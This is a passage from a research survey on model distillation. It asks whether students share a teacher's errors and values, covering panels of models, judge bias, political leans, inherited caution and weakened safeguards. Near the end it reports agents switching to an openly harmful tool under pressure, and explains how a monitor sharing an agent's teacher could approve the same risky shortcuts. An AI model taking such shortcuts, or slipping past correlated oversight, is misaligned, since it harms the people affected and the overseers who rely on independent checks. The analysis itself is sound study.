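where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$ are the variances of the two parts. If the common part has twice the variance of the individual part, $r$ is about 0.67. The formula is the same whether $b$ comes from a teacher, a web page or the wording of the question. To separate them, researchers need to change the teacher and keep everything else the same.

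*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares student classifiers from particle physics, each trained both with and without a teacher. The classifiers sort jets, sprays of particles from collisions, into interesting ones and background. In all 30 pairs tested, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without one. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to label it interesting if its own teacher did. Two students with different designs made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher.

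The students also made far fewer mistakes with distillation than without it on background jets that the teacher correctly rejected. A shared teacher can therefore make two models both more accurate and less independent.

No comparable experiment on language models appears in the studies above, which mostly compare finished models whose teachers are unknown. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, come closest to sorting models by lineage. They gave 32 models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and measured the overlap between the models' 20 most likely next tokens. After subtracting the overlap found between unrelated prompts, they got these averages:

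| Relationship between the models | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same training data, different weights | 0.35 |
| A base model and a model fine-tuned from it | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

Training on the same data made models about as similar as sharing weights did. This held for models that three organisations trained on the Pile, even with different vocabularies and designs. Shared web data is therefore a serious alternative to shared teachers as an explanation for shared mistakes, though models that agree on likely tokens don't necessarily make the same errors.

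The table has no row for a shared teacher. Wu and colleagues left out the six pairs among R1's Qwen students because those models have the same teacher but different base models. In their only relevant result, before any correction, the 14-billion-weight student resembled the 32-billion-weight student (0.47) about as much as it resembled its own base model (0.46). Both students started from Qwen2.5 models, so their resemblance may not come from R1.

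In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models already lean towards the same answers after pretraining. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics, then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five, the model favoured one image that wasn't in the fine-tuning data, such as a river for time. Adding one example with the favoured image raised that image's share of the answers to between 48% and 92%. Adding one implausible example, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect.

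This suggests that a teacher's answers strengthen students' existing tendencies more easily than they create new ones. But five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor were enough to teach it. A large distillation dataset could repeat a teacher's mistake hundreds of times, so a teacher could probably introduce new mistakes too.

Two theoretical results suggest that students of the same teacher should share its consistent mistakes but not its occasional ones. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows, for a simple linear model, that random noise in a teacher's answers makes separately trained students disagree more. If two developers download the same file of stored answers, however, their students would see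 the same occasional mistakes and could share those too.

Researchers could test this on language models by planting a mistake in a teacher, as *ErrOPD* (2026) does to study on-policy distillation. Its teachers learned to stop after the seventh item in a list of eight about a fifth of the time, which the students almost never did before distillation. Someone could plant a false fact in one of two otherwise identical teachers, train students from different families on each, and count the errors the students share. Until that is done, it is unknown how much of the agreement on Hugging Face and HELM comes from teachers.

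### Panels of models

People often ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. If three independent models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Suppose a panel of three models decides by majority vote, and each model is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the panel is right 89.6% of the time. If they share every error, they always vote together and the panel is right 80% of the time. In an intermediate case, they give one shared answer on 40% of questions and vote independently on the rest. Their errors then correlate at 0.4, and the panel is right about 85.8% of the time.

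For larger panels, it helps to calculate how many independent models would give the same information. Averaging $n$ independent scores of variance $\sigma^2$ gives a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If each pair of scores correlates at $r$, the variance is $\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)/n$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five models with a correlation of $r = 0.6$ are equivalent to $5/3.4 \approx 1.5$ independent ones. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number of independent models, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/r$, about 1.7 here.

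Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

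The questions' ambiguity doesn't explain most of the gap, although some of these errors may be reasonable readings. Adjusting for how much people disagreed about each question accounted for 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer adjustment. Methods that give better models more weight closed at most 11% of the gap.

In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. These comparisons slightly favor the single model, because the researchers identified it after seeing the scores. Someone with a new problem may not know which model to trust, and using a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

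Shared errors can also affect people who never chose to use a model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants. Each employer interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$) if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been rejected because they were a poor fit for the job, not because the models made the same mistake.

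Developers sometimes distil from several teachers at once to get more varied data. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns that this may add less variety than they hope, because models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended questions. As described earlier, critics have questioned how strong that similarity is. The earlier formula for correlated judges also applies to teachers. If five teachers' errors correlate at 0.6, a student gets little more protection from mistakes than it would from one or two independent teachers.

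### Models that judge similar models

Researchers and companies also use language models to grade other models' answers. Without an answer key, the grading model has to rely on its own knowledge, and it will tend to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and marks a model's answers correct when they match its own. The model is right on 60. Both are right on 56 questions and give the same wrong answer on 12, so the judge awards 68 points, which is 8 too many. It added 12 points for shared mistakes and took away 4 where only the model was right. If their errors were independent, the judge would have awarded only about 51.

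Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge on HELM. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure the models' accuracy and similarity. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

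The bias extended beyond a judge's own family. Scores rose with the similarity between judge and model for all nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation arises because better models resemble good judges more closely, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral score, particularly if the judge and the model it scores learned from the same teacher.

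If a developer uses such a judge as a grader in reinforcement learning, the bias can affect the model's weights as well as its scores. A model that is rewarded for the grader's mistakes will repeat them more often, and then score higher when the same grader tests it later. Checking a sample of the grades against human answers would reveal this, provided the sample includes questions the grader gets wrong.

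Similar mistakes may also reduce how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They improved more when their initial mistakes were less like those of the smaller model. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A developer choosing between two equally accurate teachers might therefore do better with the one whose mistakes are less like the student's.

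## Are the values of distilled models independent?

Researchers can count the mistakes two models share when a test has an answer key, but no key exists for a question such as whether a patient with advanced cancer should accept a harsh treatment that may add two months of life. If two companies' chatbots both recommend the treatment, the patient may think she has two independent opinions. She may have only one if both chatbots learned from the same teacher model how to weigh length of life against comfort.

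### What independence means

Two models' values are independent if knowing one model's answer to a question of value tells you nothing about the other's beyond what their common human sources explain. Those sources are the books, web pages and human ratings that most developers draw on. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two answers and $H$ stands for the human sources, independence means that

$$P(V_B \mid V_A, H) = P(V_B \mid H)$$

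The definition treats human sources separately because agreement between two models is, by itself, little evidence of whether their values are independent. For example, nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog, and two models that learned this separately from human writing will agree about it.

Diversity is how much the models' answers differ, and models can be diverse without being independent. Suppose a teacher's influence makes two students each recommend the harsh treatment 20 percentage points more often. One company then trains its student to put more weight on comfort. The students might now recommend the treatment in 50% and 80% of cases, but both figures would still be 20 points lower without the teacher's influence. Independence is also different from correctness. Independent models can both be wrong because the human writing they learned from was wrong, and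 two students of a good teacher can both be right.

The argument that distilled models lack independent values has three premises: many models learn from a few teachers, teaching passes on values as well as skills, and later training doesn't erase those values. If all three hold, a flaw in one teacher can appear in many students, and agreement among models is weak evidence that an answer is sound. Suppose a patient has no idea which of two options is better and asks two chatbots, each of which picks the better one 70% of the time. The first recommendation should make her 70% confident in that option. If the second chatbot independently recommends the same option, her confidence should rise to $0.49/(0.49+0.09) \approx 84\%$. If both chatbots only repeat the view of a shared teacher, it should stay at 70%.

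### How few teachers there are

Public records support the claim that small open models learn from a few teachers. Jang and colleagues tested twelve descendants of R1 from several research teams, and all twelve started from two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Dream-7B learned from answers by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at least four public models build on it.

For large commercial models, the evidence of shared teachers consists mostly of accusations. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and in late June it accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on them. If all four accusations are correct, models from four prominent Chinese developers share a teacher. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5, which sometimes calls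 itself Claude, so Claude may also be an indirect teacher of an American competitor's model.

The case against independence is weaker for the leading American labs, which routinely distil their own models. Distilling a larger Claude into a smaller one doesn't tie Anthropic's values to anyone else's. Many students also have several teachers, which dilutes each teacher's influence, but only as far as the teachers' values differ.

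### Whether values travel with skills

Opinions can pass from teacher to student, much as attitudes to harm did in Tang and Yen's experiments. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Pew survey questions that majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They trained versions of a Llama base model to answer like one group or the other. These teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics problems. The researchers trained three small base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the answers.

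Each student's score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, where $n_1$ is the number of questions on which it gave one group's majority answer and $n_2$ is the number on which it gave the other's. A model that sides with Democrats 60 times and Republicans 40 times scores 0.6. Students of opposed teachers differed in the expected direction for every student model, question set and pair of groups. The Llama student is a poor test of transfer between families, since Meta made it from Llama 3.1, which belongs to the teacher's own family. The Qwen and OLMo students also shifted, although Qwen shifted least.

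Training also exaggerated the opinions in the data. When Liu and colleagues varied the mix of the two groups' answers, models that answered directly sided with the larger group more often than the training examples did. Having the models reason first mostly removed this effect. The exaggeration matters for independence because it comes from the teacher's own training, so students that inherit it share something that their common human sources don't explain. A teacher that only passed on the balance of human opinion would not add this similarity.

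Both studies used teachers that researchers had deliberately biased. A commercial assistant's leanings may be milder, so its students may shift less. Distillation also fails to transfer some positions. Qwen kept its answers on China after training on Claude's text, and Mansurov and colleagues found that triggered refusals barely transferred through sampled text. The premise therefore seems sound for general leanings, but doubtful for specific positions that the developer has trained into the student.

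### Whether later training removes them

Later training can erase a model's political lean, depending on the kind of training. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of a Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one again on different mixtures of opinion. Supervised fine-tuning erased the original lean of all eleven, and a mixture with 40% to 60% Democratic answers brought each version's agreement to 0.5.

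By contrast, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers, left the models close to where they had started when the mixture was balanced. A model with an extreme lean reached 0.5 only when a clear majority of the examples came from the opposing group. Some models whose training included reinforcement learning never reached balance on any mixture. A developer who wants to remove an inherited lean with DPO would therefore need to know its direction and approximate strength.

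Tang and Yen's results fit this pattern. Preference training preserved more of the gap between students of different teachers than supervised fine-tuning did, though the supervised students also almost stopped avoiding harm.

A lean that a developer has trained out may also come back. In the longer training sequences, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models once more on the opposing group's answers. Models that had shifted from Republican to Democratic before this lost 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for models that had leaned Democratic throughout. These leans came from direct training on opinions, so it's only an inference that inherited leans behave the same way. If they do, a customer who adapts a model could bring back a teacher's influence that the developer thought was gone.

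*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) suggests that a trait can also persist without showing in a model's behaviour. It tracks a trait through ten generations of distillation, with each student becoming the next teacher. After the tenth, a probe for the trait still scored about 58% of the original teacher's level, although a model may not show the trait outside the setting it was trained in. The study used a single configuration, and commercial developers apply much more varied training between generations.

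### Comparing values across developers

If shared teachers had made models' values alike, models from different developers should show some similarity in their values. The evidence is mixed. Models looked alike in *Artificial Hivemind*, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). They looked different in Kirgis (2025), *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026).

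| Study | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Hivemind* | 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, 50 answers each | Average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models |
| *Cultivating Pluralism* | 21 models and 15,000 people in five countries | All 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, while people varied widely |
| *Agreement Is Not Alignment* | Models' and human annotators' moral judgments | Frontier models agreed with one another 91.2% of the time, annotators 88.1% |
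| Kirgis | Models from most major providers and a national sample, on a moral questionnaire | Models relied on different moral foundations, and more so as they grew more capable |
| *Stress-Testing Model Specs* | Twelve models on over 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another | Systematic differences between model families |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | Models' and physicians' clinical decisions | No evidence that models varied less than physicians |

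These results can all be true, because twenty-one models can fall on the same side of the human average and still rank values differently when a scenario forces a choice. Scenarios that researchers wrote to set values against each other also bring out differences that don't show up in everyday requests. These differences don't prove that the models' values are independent. Two models distilled from the same teacher can give different clinical advice because their companies trained them differently, and still share some of the teacher's leanings.

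The moral judgments allow a rough test of the definition. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority in 88% to 89% of cases. If they departed from the majority independently, two of them would agree in at most $0.886^2 + 0.114^2 \approx 80\%$ of cases. The actual figure is 91.2%, so these models often depart from the majority together. The majority view can't explain this much agreement, but human sources might. On a case that split the annotators almost evenly, for example, several models could side with the same large minority because that view is common in human writing.

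Human sources are also the main difficulty in interpreting *Artificial Hivemind*. Its most similar pairs of models included DeepSeek-V3 with a Qwen model (0.82) and DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o (0.81), and the researchers suggest shared data or contamination as possible causes without testing either. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, critics labelled the metaphors for time in 2,150 of the original answers. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, and the supposed second main idea, weaving, appeared in 3.3%. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned a common human habit. The critics tried to collect human answers to check, but dropped the results because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

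*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after adjusting for how the answers were structured. This suggests that human writing doesn't fully explain the similarity between models, though it doesn't show what else contributes.

### Separating the teacher from the training recipe

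None of these comparisons separates the effect of a shared teacher from that of similar post-training. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* attributes the similarity to shared architectures, the shared goal of predicting the next token, and overlapping alignment methods. Fortier and colleagues trace part of it to pretraining. Any of these could make two models alike even if neither had trained on another model's answers.

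Researchers have isolated the teacher's effect on other kinds of behaviour. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) fine-tuned a model on output from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared its tool use with Claude's and with that of DeepSeek R1, which was not its teacher. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to R1 fell by 0.05. If fine-tuning had only made the model more like any capable assistant, both similarities should have risen.

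In a related comparison, Wu and colleagues looked at the first words of answers. A Llama-based student was 0.10 closer to DeepSeek-V3 than a comparable Llama model without distillation. But among the 13 models they compared with DeepSeek-V3, data from a shared lab accounted for most of the agreement.

Distillation doesn't explain every resemblance between models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) predicted that shared lineage would explain why small models organise true and false statements internally in a similar way. It then tested two models that had been trained without a teacher. One of them, TinyLlama, scored 0.831, the same as a distilled Llama model of similar size and design. The prediction failed, so similarity alone doesn't show that two models had the same teacher.

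Tang and Yen, and Liu and colleagues, did change the teacher and measure students' values. Their experiments show that a teacher can make students' values alike, but not how much of the agreement among commercial models arose this way. To compare the effects of the teacher and the post-training recipe, researchers could take two teachers that differ in one value and two recipes, and train a student on each combination. The invented figures below give the share of cases in which each student recommends the harsh treatment.

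| | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 70% | 62% |
| Teacher B | 50% | 42% |

In this example, the teacher accounts for 20 points and the recipe for 8. If the real numbers were the other way round, companies that hire similar raters and use similar methods would be a bigger concern than companies that copy each other.

### Too much inheritance or too little

Anthropic has the opposite worry, that students inherit too little. In a February 2026 post, it argues that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop a model from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. On this view, students gain the teacher's skills without its restraint, and open release then makes those skills available to anyone. Anthropic offers no tests of distilled models to support this, but the claim is plausible because, by its account, the three companies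 mostly collected answers about code, tool use and reasoning, which give a student few refusals to learn from.

Kini and colleagues found that the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 complied with more harmful requests than ordinary chat models and agreed with stereotypes more often (10.5% against 4.9%). But the distilled models were better at protecting private information. When three examples in the prompt encouraged a leak, they leaked the information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models, partly because they declined more often. As with the refusals, some of these differences may come from the chat models' safety training rather than from R1.

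A distilled model can inherit too much of its teacher's general priorities and too little of its refusals. Refusals appear mainly in answers to harmful requests, which a developer may never collect, whereas general priorities can affect almost any answer. A student trained on Claude's answers could therefore fail to inherit Claude's refusal to explain how to make a pathogen, yet still inherit its view of how much comfort matters to a dying patient. Testing only for refusals would miss that inherited view.

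There is also a good case for wanting students to inherit caution. A developer that does little safety work of its own would still get some of the teacher's caution in its model. In Tang and Yen's experiments, students distilled from a harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than they had before distillation. On questions such as whether to help someone make a nerve agent, independence matters much less than having every model answer well.

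A developer can't easily choose which kinds of caution a student model inherits. The same students also became more reluctant when only property was at stake. A teacher that wrongly discourages patients from pain relief would spread that caution too, and if most chatbots shared it, patients would have trouble finding one that disagreed. Shared caution is most valuable where people already agree about the harm, but it does the most damage on questions where they reasonably disagree.

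Researchers could test each view on the same students. Anthropic's view is right if students of a careful teacher and students of a careless one help with weapons requests about equally often after training on as much ordinary data as a company might collect. König and colleagues' result, in which students picked up weakened refusals from a teacher's harmless answers, counts somewhat against that view, although their students shared the teacher's base model. The worry about too much inheritance is right if students' choices in everyday dilemmas still depend on the teacher after full commercial post-training. Inherited caution is a benefit if students decline dangerous requests more often without becoming less useful on harmless ones.

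### Models that oversee, grade or bargain with each other

Companies increasingly have one model approve another's actions. Suppose an agent would try a risky shortcut in 30% of cases, and its monitor would approve the shortcut in 30%. If these tendencies are independent, the agent takes an approved shortcut in 9% of cases. If both models learned from one teacher to accept the same risks, the figure is 30%, because the monitor approves every shortcut the agent tries.

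Inherited attitudes can affect actions as well as advice. Tang and Yen also tested their students as agents whose permitted method kept failing while pressure to finish the task grew. Students of the harm-accepting teacher switched to an openly harmful tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher, for both Qwen2.5 and Granite and under all six kinds of pressure. The pattern was less consistent when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name. A monitor distilled from the same teacher might approve the switch, so a company that uses one should have people review some of the actions it approves as well as those it blocks.

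A student model can also pick up values from the model that grades its answers. If Claude graded answers for DeepSeek, as Anthropic alleges, and gave higher scores to medical advice that favoured comfort, DeepSeek's model would learn to favour comfort too. Model judges already tend to overrate models that make the same mistakes they do, and a shared bias about values would be harder to catch because people don't agree on the right grade. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each example, and found that model judges matched people least well on answers people disagreed about.

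Shared values can also cause problems when two agents negotiate for different people. If a tenant's agent and a landlord's agent inherited the same idea of a fair rent increase from one teacher, they may settle quickly, which saves both sides time. But they may also both give little weight to something the tenant cares about, such as how much notice she gets. The studies of values described here test models one at a time, so they don't measure how often this happens. If developers disclose the teacher models, a tenant could check by having an agent with a different teacher negotiate the same lease and comparing the terms.
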